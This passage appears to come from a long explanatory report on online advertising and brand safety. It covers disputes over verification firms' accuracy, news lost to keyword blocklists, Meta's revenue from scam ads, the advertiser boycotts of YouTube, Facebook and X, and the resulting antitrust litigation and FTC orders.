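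DoubleVerify called Adalytics's results "manufactured". It objected in *Upholding Accuracy* (2024) that Adalytics had searched for racist terms and did not know the advertisers' settings. Some advertisers choose only to monitor their ads, and others approve a whole site regardless of how DoubleVerify rates its pages. DoubleVerify also said that all of its code in the screenshots it had received belonged to services for the website, not the advertiser. IAS also criticized the methodology, according to Digiday's *AI Briefing*.

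These objections are good reasons not to treat the examples as a failure rate, which Adalytics did not claim to measure. But the objections do not explain the IAS ratings, which do not depend on whether an advertiser chose to block anything. The billing references also suggest that at least some advertisers had bought more than monitoring, though they do not show the exact settings.

A second investigation, by Adalytics (2025), found ads from major companies on an image-sharing site that accepted anonymous uploads. NCMEC had notified the site dozens of times between 2021 and 2023 that it was hosting child sexual abuse material. Several large advertisers told Adalytics that their verification firms had marked 100% of their measured ads there as safe. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed to Marketing Brew (2025) that two images Adalytics had reported were abuse material. In a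 letter that Senator Blackburn's office published, US senators asked IAS why it had continued to allow clients' ads on the site.

DoubleVerify's *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025) puts the site's share of the ads it had measured in the previous 30 days at 0.000047%, or 470 in every billion. It adds that the company had blocked tens of thousands of ads there, and that Adalytics had no data showing ads from DoubleVerify's clients next to abuse material. DoubleVerify also said that it classifies a page only once the page gets enough ad traffic, so pages can go unclassified even if nobody tries to evade the filter. A site with a million pages that each show 20 ads would show 20 million ads, yet every page might remain unclassified. Advertisers can avoid unclassified pages, and DoubleVerify says that most users of its main pre-bid service do. After Adalytics's report, DoubleVerify blocked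 the site and began reviewing similar ones.

DoubleVerify has since sued Adalytics over a March 2025 report on ads shown to bots, automated visitors that cannot buy anything. DoubleVerify argues that Adalytics ignored a later step, in which DoubleVerify removes such views from clients' bills. It also says that at least 62 of the report's 115 screenshots had no apparent connection to its customers. In April 2026, a federal judge let most of the suit proceed, including claims of defamation and false advertising. According to Tushnet, the judge had doubts about some of DoubleVerify's allegations, and the ruling does not settle whose account is right. The two companies compete for clients, so both have a commercial interest in the answer.

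An independent study, *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, compared ratings from DoubleVerify, IAS and Oracle for 4,352 articles on 51 news sites and found that they often conflicted. When two firms disagree about an article, at least one of them will either let an ad run beside content the advertiser wanted to avoid or deny ad revenue to acceptable news.

### Ads withheld from legitimate news

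Many advertisers also use blocklists, which keep their ads off articles containing words such as "shoot", "attack" or "strike", even if the article is about football. Reach, the largest news publisher in the UK, told The Media Leader that such lists had wrongly flagged 45% of its coverage of the Euro 2024 final and 47% of its coverage of the 2025 Super Bowl. Advertisers often add words during a crisis and rarely remove them later.

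IAS and Reuters found that word lists would have blocked more than half of the pages on Reuters' site that IAS considered suitable for ads, AdExchanger reports. On the lifestyle page, the affected articles accounted for 13.5% of ad views. The share of pages can differ greatly from the share of views because a few popular articles attract much of the audience.

Estimates of the lost income are much less certain. A study that the security firm CHEQ (2019) commissioned from the University of Baltimore's business school put it at $2.8 billion a year for US news publishers, and Digiday's *The ‘sperm whale’ problem* gives $3.2 billion for the US, the UK, Japan and Australia combined. Jo Allan recalls that Newsworks, a trade body for UK news publishers, predicted early in the pandemic that blocking terms such as "coronavirus" would cost its industry up to £50 million.

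To calculate how much a publisher loses when word lists block ads, researchers have to know whether other advertisers fill the blocked slots. Suppose a publisher sells 100 million ad views at $5 per thousand, and word lists block 13.5% of them. The publisher loses $67,500 if those slots stay empty, but only $27,000 if other advertisers fill them at $3 per thousand.

These losses come from advertisers' own choices and ordinary classification errors, and there is no sign that anyone attacked the word lists. Better classifiers could replace many of the words on them, and DoubleVerify wants to limit the lists to pages it has not classified. One publisher complained to Digiday that verification firms had built a large business on blocking and were profiting at his company's expense.

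### How fraudulent ads get past review

Platforms filter ads as well as posts, and usually check the web page that an ad links to. A fraudulent advertiser can set up this page so that visitors who appear to work for the platform see an ordinary shop, while people who click on the ad see a fake investment scheme. This is called cloaking, and it can work even when the classifier correctly judges the page it receives, because victims are shown a different one. Advertisers can also change a page after the platform approves it. To catch this, platforms have to revisit pages and make their visits look like those of ordinary users.

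Consultants whom Meta hired in 2024 found that Chinese companies were selling tools to hide advertisers' identities and make fraudulent ads look harmless. The Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles that revealed this, based on a large set of internal Meta documents. One expert warned in PPC Land that banned advertisers can adjust their "evasion settings" and try again until some get through. Neither account covers how often cloaking succeeds.

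Some advertisers can run prohibited ads without disguising them. In November 2025, Horwitz placed ads on Facebook and Instagram that asked whether people wanted a return of 10% a week, which breaks Meta's rules against get-rich-quick schemes. He told the agencies he hired that he intended to break the rules, and they let him use accounts that belonged to Meta's large Chinese partners. When software flags an ad from such an account, Meta keeps showing it until a person has reviewed it. His ads reached more than 20,000 users. The test confirmed that the weakness existed, but a single test can't show how many scammers used it.

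### Meta's income from scam ads

In late 2024, Meta staff estimated that the company showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. "Higher risk" ads are those with clear signs of fraud. A broader estimate also included ads for banned goods. The table lists Reuters' main findings alongside replies from Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone.

| Internal documents | Meta's reply |
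|---|---|
| Scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion | The estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads, and the true figure was lower |
| Meta banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged other suspects more | Higher prices make suspects less competitive, and tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue |
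| In the first half of 2025, the team that vets suspicious advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| Staff searched Meta's public ad library as regulators would, and deleted the scams they found, to make them "not findable" | Deleting these ads also removed them from the platforms |

Stone did not give a corrected figure to replace the 10.1%. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. Neither number measures how many scam ads remained.

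Meta's software had already flagged many of the advertisers responsible, but they fell below the 95% threshold for a ban, so much of the problem was not evasion. If the software correctly gave 1,000 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent, banning them all would stop about 900 scammers and wrongly exclude about 100 honest businesses. Under the 95% threshold, all 1,000 would stay. Meta accepted more missed violations in return for fewer wrong removals, as it did with posts in 2025, but the missed ad violations also brought in money.

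Charging suspected scammers more costs Meta less revenue than banning them. If a scammer who spent $100 now buys 30% fewer ads at prices 20% higher, Meta still earns $84, whereas a ban would cost it the full $100. The revenue limit, if staff treated it as one, was also tight, at about $135 million for the half-year. That was less than 4% of the $3.5 billion Meta earned every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk". Honest ads that the team blocked by mistake also counted toward the limit.

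Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that stronger enforcement worked. Ads for scams and other banned content brought in about 19% of Meta's revenue from these advertisers in 2024, or more than $3 billion. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. An internal document links the change to a "follow-up" from Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had asked for greater efforts against scams everywhere.

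Other failures came from the rules themselves. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta staff found that only 23% broke the company's written policies. The rest broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", so a filter that enforced the written policies perfectly would still have left them up.

Authorities had begun to respond by the end of 2025. In December, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, accusing it of knowingly exposing users to fraud and profiting from it. Meta disputes the accusation. Two US senators called for federal investigations, and the European Commission formally asked Meta how it manages scam ads. Taiwan fined the company about $590,000 for four violations during the year.

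More recent figures cover scams in both ads and ordinary posts. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a report by Denmark's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, examined notices from "trusted flaggers", organizations whose reports platforms must prioritize under the DSA. Those sent to Facebook in the second half of 2025 were largely about scams. Facebook took 3 actions for every 100 items reported, compared with 62 for TikTok. Some of the gap may reflect differences in what the flaggers reported or how the companies count.

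### The incentive to miss an ad

When a filter misses a hateful post, advertisers may leave. When it misses a scam ad, the scammer is the paying customer, and most of the harm falls on users. A simple model shows how this can affect the threshold. Suppose an ad earns the platform R, the chance that it is fraudulent is p, and a fraudulent ad eventually costs the platform C in fines, lost users and lost honest advertisers. A ban then pays only if

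p > R / C

If the ad earns the platform $100 and fraud would cost it $105, a ban pays only when the platform is more than 95% certain of fraud. If fraud would cost it $500, the threshold falls to 20%. If fraud would cost it less than $100, a ban never pays. This calculation leaves out the victim's losses unless a court, a regulator or departing users make the platform bear them.

The documents don't show that Meta chose 95% this way, but its staff did compare fines with income. They expected penalties of up to $1 billion, far less than a year's income from the riskiest scam ads. Meta decided against checking every advertiser's identity, which would have cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of revenue. Stone called such checks only one of many tools and denied that Meta acts only when regulators force it to.

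Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for each scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff concluded that the fines would exceed its profit there, and the company quickly verified its advertisers. In Meta's own tests, verification in Taiwan and Singapore reduced scam ads by up to 29%. Taiwan's government reports a 96% fall in investment scam ads, but it had also introduced other measures, including its own AI system to scan Meta's ads. Meta's software also showed the blocked ads more often to people in other countries, which moved part of the problem abroad and recovered much of the lost revenue.

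Platforms that depend on ad income can make different choices about verifying advertisers. Google, which also depends on advertising, announced in 2020 that it would verify all its advertisers and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. An internal Meta review that year concluded that scammers found it easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google's.

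## Advertiser boycotts: causes, losses and lawsuits

An advertiser that finds its ads beside harmful posts can complain, change its settings or stop buying. When many companies stop at about the same time, people usually call it a boycott, whether or not they coordinated. The best-known cases affected YouTube in 2017, Facebook in July 2020 and Twitter, now X, from late 2022. None appears to have followed a documented attack on a content filter.

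### YouTube in 2017

In February 2017 The Times of London reported that ads for well-known brands were running on YouTube videos by supporters of Islamic State and neo-Nazi groups. YouTube shares ad income with people who upload videos, so some of the brands' money may have gone to extremists. The newspaper published more examples in March, and the British government, The Guardian and the UK arm of the advertising agency Havas stopped buying ads. AT&T, Verizon, Johnson & Johnson and other large US companies followed within days. The press put the total at about 250 brands.

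The main cause was ordinary filter failure, combined with a policy of allowing ads on almost any video. YouTube's software had neither removed the videos nor kept ads off them, and there were no reports that the uploaders had disguised them. Google said the bad placements made up less than 0.001% of its top advertisers' ad views, but the newspaper needed only a few examples for its story.

Procter & Gamble returned to YouTube after about a year and AT&T after nearly two. Analysts at the bank Nomura Instinet estimated that the boycott could cost Google $750 million. YouTube still earned $8.15 billion from ads in 2017 and $11.16 billion in 2018, according to figures its parent company, Alphabet, published later. If the analysts were right, YouTube lost about 8% of what it would otherwise have earned in 2017, but no published figure confirms their estimate.

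A smaller boycott followed in November 2017, when Mars, Adidas and others found their ads on videos of children that had attracted sexual comments. The BBC reported that part of YouTube's system for reporting such comments had not worked properly for more than a year, which was another ordinary fault. Google then promised to have more than 10,000 people dealing with harmful content in 2018.

### Creators whose videos lost their ads

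YouTube also restricted which videos could carry ads, and many creators lost income. In April 2017 it began requiring channels to have 10,000 lifetime views before they could earn anything. In January 2018 it raised the requirement to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous year. YouTube said that 99% of the channels affected by the second change had earned less than $100 in the past year. Each of these channels therefore lost little, and the loss came from a deliberate rule rather than a filter error.

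YouTube used a classifier to assess whether each video on larger channels suited advertisers. Videos classified as unsuitable stayed up but carried few or no ads, which creators called demonetization. In October 2017 YouTube said an improved classifier would reduce the number of such videos by 30%. The expected reduction suggests that the earlier version had wrongly restricted many videos, although a more lenient policy would also have lowered the number.

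A creator can lose most of a video's income even if an appeal succeeds. Suppose a video gets 100,000 views, 60,000 of them in the first three days, and earns $3 per thousand views. If YouTube withholds ads for those three days and then admits its mistake, the creator loses $180 out of $300. Removal statistics don't include this kind of error, because YouTube never took the video down.

Creators also suspected that the classifier treated some subjects unfairly. In 2019 a group of YouTubers uploaded short videos with different words in the titles. They reported that videos with words such as "gay" or "lesbian" in the title often lost ads, and got them back when they replaced the word with a neutral one such as "happy". YouTube denied having a list of LGBTQ words that triggered demonetization. A classifier can produce the same pattern without a list if it has learned to associate those words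 with sexual content.

### Facebook in July 2020

On 29 May 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, President Trump posted that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter hid the message behind a warning that it glorified violence, while Facebook decided that it broke no rule and left it up. On 17 June a coalition of civil rights groups, including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, launched Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign asking companies to stop advertising on Facebook in July.

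More than 1,000 companies, including Verizon and The North Face, joined the Stop Hate for Profit boycott of Facebook in July 2020. Coca-Cola and Starbucks paused their social media ads without joining. Most participants returned in August, but Unilever kept its US ads off Facebook for the rest of the year.

The boycott was mainly a protest against Facebook's policy. The company's leaders had decided to allow Trump's post, so even a perfect filter would not have removed it. The campaign also complained about hate groups that Facebook's rules already banned, so missed violations played some part.

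Facebook's third-quarter revenue rose 22% from a year earlier, to $21.5 billion. Its 100 largest advertisers had accounted for 16% of revenue in the second quarter. Even if all 100 had stopped advertising on Facebook worldwide for all of July, the direct loss would have been about 5% of a normal quarter's revenue. The actual loss was probably smaller, since many of them did not take part. Facebook also had more than nine million other advertisers, and when a large buyer leaves the ad auction, another buyer wins the slot at a slightly lower price.

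The pandemic makes the boycott's effect harder to isolate. Many companies were already cutting their advertising, so some could join the boycott at little cost, while a boom in online shopping led others to buy more ads.

Facebook made several changes during and after the campaign. In late June it said it would label rule-breaking posts that it left up because they were newsworthy, and it widened its ban on hateful ads. It agreed to an outside audit of its brand-safety controls, banned Holocaust denial in October and hired a vice president for civil rights the following January. Civil rights auditors had been pressing the company for two years, so the boycott may have hastened some of these changes rather than caused them.

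### Twitter and X from late 2022

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. General Motors paused its ads the next day, and Volkswagen, Pfizer and General Mills soon did the same. X later alleged that at least 18 members of GARM, the industry group behind many brand-safety definitions, stopped advertising in November and December, and that dozens more cut their spending substantially (MediaPost, *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*).

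Advertisers had several reasons to worry. Musk had promised looser rules, and on 4 November he laid off about half of the staff. The Danish energy company Ørsted wrote in an email the following April that it had stopped paid ads because the platform had become unsafe after Musk fired so many people, according to MediaPost's *WFA, Advertisers Press Judge To Throw Out Musk 'Boycott' Suit*. The new paid check marks also let pranksters pose as companies. After a fake Eli Lilly account announced that insulin was free, the real company stopped its ads.

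Twitter's head of safety, Yoel Roth, said that in those first days about 300 accounts, nearly all of them inauthentic, posted more than 50,000 tweets containing a particular slur. This abuse came close to an attack on moderation, but the accounts posted the slur openly and did not try to deceive the filter. The tweets may have added to advertisers' fears, though the purchase, the layoffs and the check marks would have given advertisers reason to leave anyway.

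Hickey and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher after Musk bought the platform than in the months before, and that the increase lasted until at least May 2023. Their data cannot show how much of the increase came from changed rules, fewer moderators or new users.

A second wave of advertisers left in November 2023, and Musk's conduct was a direct cause. He replied approvingly to an antisemitic post on 15 November, and Media Matters published its screenshots of ads beside hateful posts the next day. IBM, Apple, Disney and other companies stopped advertising within days. The two events were so close together that nobody can say how many companies would have left over the screenshots alone. Two weeks later, Musk used an obscenity to tell departing advertisers that he did not want them back.

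X, formerly Twitter, had much larger losses than YouTube or Facebook. Musk said in July 2023 that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Twitter had earned $4.5 billion from ads in 2021. The research firm EMARKETER forecast about $2.3 billion for X in 2025, which it expected to be the first year of growth since Musk bought the company. Twitter was more vulnerable because about 85% of its ad income came from campaigns that promote a brand's image, which companies can easily move elsewhere. Facebook earned far more from small businesses that depend on its ads for sales.

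X introduced new controls over where ads appear and hired Linda Yaccarino, an advertising executive, to run the company, but it did not return to Twitter's old rules. Some of the companies that left in 2023 came back the next year with much smaller budgets. Comcast, IBM, Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery and Lionsgate together spent less than $3.3 million on X in the first nine months of 2024, down from $170 million in the same period of 2023, according to estimates by the research firm MediaRadar.

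### Whether advertisers' money changes moderation

Facebook removed 9.6 million items of hate speech in the first quarter of 2020 and 22.5 million in the second. The boycott campaign began only two weeks before the second quarter ended, and Facebook attributed much of the increase to automated detection in more languages. Removals were almost unchanged in the third quarter, at 22.1 million, and rose to 26.9 million in the fourth. There is no sign in these figures that the boycott quickly led Facebook to remove more, but a slower effect cannot be ruled out, because nobody knows how many posts Facebook would have removed without it.

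There appears to be no good estimate of how much a boycott changes a platform's moderation. Economists have mostly studied the incentives with mathematical models. In these models, removing unsafe content makes ad space more valuable but may also drive away users who like that content. As an invented example, suppose stricter moderation reduces ad views by 5% and raises their price by 3%. Revenue changes by a factor of

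0.95 × 1.03 ≈ 0.98

so the platform loses about 2% and has no financial reason to act. If advertisers threaten a boycott that would lower prices by 10%, stricter moderation becomes the cheaper choice.

Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content Moderation and Advertising in Social Media Platforms*, conclude that a platform will tend to remove less unsafe content than would be best for society if users and advertisers have similar preferences about it. If their preferences conflict, the platform may remove too much. Demonetized YouTube videos may be an example of such a conflict, because viewers wanted to watch them but many advertisers did not want to pay for them.

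In another model, from *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022), a platform funded by subscriptions always gains from better moderation technology, but one funded by ads may not. An ad-funded platform might therefore underinvest in defences against evasion until advertisers or regulators complain.

An experiment supports the assumption that moderation can cost a platform money. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer ads. The experiment did not measure whether advertisers would pay more for ads on a less toxic site, so it does not show the net effect on revenue.

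### X's case against the advertisers

On 6 August 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), which ran GARM, and several WFA member companies. X alleged that a "massive advertiser boycott" had cost it billions of dollars (Associated Press, *Elon Musk declares ‘war’ on advertisers with fresh lawsuit alleging ‘massive boycott’*, 2024). A few weeks earlier, a Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives had accused GARM of organizing boycotts. The WFA closed GARM three days after X sued.

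Some companies settled early. The final version of the complaint named ten advertisers: Abbott, Colgate-Palmolive, CVS, Lego, Mars, Nestlé, Ørsted, Pinterest, Shell and Tyson. The table compares the main arguments, using MediaPost's reports and X Corp.'s *Plaintiff X Corporation’s Response to Defendants’ Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

| Issue | X | The WFA and advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| GARM's standards | Members agreed to limit or stop spending on platforms that violated them, and expected other members to do the same | The standards were voluntary, and there were no "GARM Rules" |
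| Ørsted's email | Ørsted wrote that it had stopped paid ads based on GARM's recommendations | Ørsted also gave its own reason, Musk's staff cuts, and GARM's leader denied making a recommendation |
| Timing | Many members left or cut their spending at about the same time | Each company made its own decision |
| Harm | X lost billions, and its auction prices collapsed | X lost business in a free market |

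Similar timing is weak evidence of an agreement, because competitors often react in the same way to the same news. US courts therefore require additional evidence, such as a company acting against its own interest in a way that makes sense only if others do the same. X argued that Ørsted did this. The advertisers could answer that avoiding a platform in turmoil served each company's interest, whatever the others did.

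X also claimed that the WFA had boasted of reducing Twitter's revenue by 80%. X seems to have been referring to an email, published by the House committee, in which GARM's leader, Rob Rakowitz, wrote that Twitter was 80% below revenue forecasts. A company can miss an ambitious forecast by much more than its revenue falls, so the 80% does not contradict Musk's own estimate that revenue fell by about half. In other emails, Rakowitz told members to make their own decisions, according to Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, a commentary that strongly favors the advertisers.

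Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on 26 March 2026 without deciding whether the advertisers had an agreement. She ruled that X's allegations, even if true, did not describe an antitrust injury, the kind of harm that US competition law exists to prevent. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) reports that lower revenue and forced price cuts were not enough to show such an injury.

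Antitrust law protects competition rather than individual competitors. Suppose X sells ad views for $5 per thousand, and the price drops to $3 after several large buyers leave. X loses $2 per thousand views, and the remaining advertisers pay less, whether the buyers conspired or left separately. The size of X's loss therefore cannot show that anyone harmed competition.

Boyle considered two ways the alleged boycott might have harmed competition. First, the advertisers might have acted on behalf of one of X's rivals to help it take over the market. X alleged that Pinterest benefited, but not that the advertisers had agreed to buy from Pinterest instead of X. Second, GARM's members might have tried to stop X from selling to other companies, but Boyle found that they had "merely decided that they would not buy from X" themselves.

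Boyle permanently dismissed X's claims against the WFA and the US companies. She dismissed those against Ørsted and some foreign branches of the other companies because her court had no jurisdiction over them, so X could sue them again elsewhere. She had already dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble on jurisdictional grounds.

### The settlement and the appeal

After losing to the WFA in court, X appealed, but the two sides settled on 29 July 2026. In a joint statement, the WFA promised not to restart GARM or form a similar initiative, according to AdNews' *Elon Musk and advertisers make up* (2026). The two sides also agreed that innovation in brand safety would benefit brands, platforms and consumers.

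X's appeal against the ten advertisers continues. In its brief of 5 August, X called the case "an unusually brazen group boycott", as quoted in MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers* (2026). The US Justice Department sided with X about a week later, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026).

In *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, the economist and law professor John Yun (2026) also supports X, arguing that a group boycott can harm competition even if none of the victim's rivals is involved. One of his examples is a 1990 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, even though the city was their customer and not a competitor. X alleges the reverse, that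 a group of buyers used their combined power against a seller.

The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, thinks Boyle mixed up two questions: whether the alleged boycott harmed competition, and whether X's losses resulted from that harm. In the institute's view, a court should assume a violation when it considers the second question, and X's losses would then qualify as antitrust injury. Even if the appeals court agrees, X could still lose the appeal on the first question, on which the institute takes no position.

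Another dispute is whether the US Constitution protects such a boycott as free speech. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that it protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who boycotted white merchants to demand equal rights. The Court refused to protect the Washington lawyers in the same way because they wanted more money for themselves. X presents GARM as a group that pursued its members' economic interests, which would place it closer to the lawyers. But the advertisers did not demand a higher payment or a lower price, and a company may also avoid hateful content because it objects to it. The Cato Institute points out that Boyle did not have to decide this issue.

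The advertisers have asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal. They argue that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk took over, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. If X wins the appeal, it will still have to prove that the companies agreed with each other to leave.

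### The Federal Trade Commission and the agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, has taken action against agencies that buy ads for brands, starting with Omnicom over its $13.5 billion purchase of a rival, Interpublic. The settlement bars Omnicom from withholding ads from publishers because of their political views unless an individual client asks it to (FTC, 2025).

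In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of illegally agreeing on common brand-safety standards. The FTC alleged that the agencies had used GARM and another trade body to set a standard under which sites with "misinformation" could become ineligible for ads altogether, as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC* (2026). Havas later settled similar allegations, which left all six of the largest agencies under settlement orders. The FTC argues that the alleged agreement was harmful because publishers lost income they could have spent on content and agencies no longer had to compete over brand safety.

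The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) binds WPP for ten years and applies to ad buying in the United States. WPP may no longer choose where its clients' ads run by using lists that rate publishers on their political views, supposed misinformation, compliance with outside journalistic standards or commitment to diversity. The ban does not cover fraudulent content. A client may still order its own list on any of these grounds, but WPP may not offer that list to other clients.

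The order should make shared errors less common. If an agency wrongly lists a news site and applies the list to 50 clients, the site loses all 50 at once. Under the order, each client has to make that decision itself. But the 50 clients may then have to do the same work separately, and small companies may not bother. The hardest cases will be videos that are both hateful and political, because an agency might not know whether it is avoiding abuse or a viewpoint.

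WPP neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu* reports the same for Publicis and Dentsu. No court has therefore tested the FTC's theory. Boyle's decision might not have protected the agencies anyway, because the FTC, unlike a private company, does not need to show antitrust injury. The agencies also buy ad space for others, whereas Boyle stressed that GARM was not this kind of intermediary.

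### The investigation of Media Matters

The FTC has had less success against Media Matters, whose report preceded the second wave of departures from X. On 20 May 2025 the agency demanded documents from the group. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), these included all communications about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation, all of the group's studies of social media advertising, and the data and code behind them.

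Media Matters sued in June, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its reporting. In August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand and found that "retaliatory animus" had motivated it (Techdirt, *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack*, 2025). In October an appeals panel voted 2–1 to keep the block temporarily (MediaPost, *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*). The court scheduled a hearing on the FTC's full appeal for 13 April 2026. On 1 May, Media Matters argued that a new Supreme Court decision in another case supported its position (Dreid, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*, 2026).

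Courts also blocked investigations of Media Matters by the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri, and Missouri dropped its case, the Cato Institute reports. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has challenged an FTC investigation and the Omnicom settlement. An appeals panel has questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about how the investigation and settlement harmed the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.
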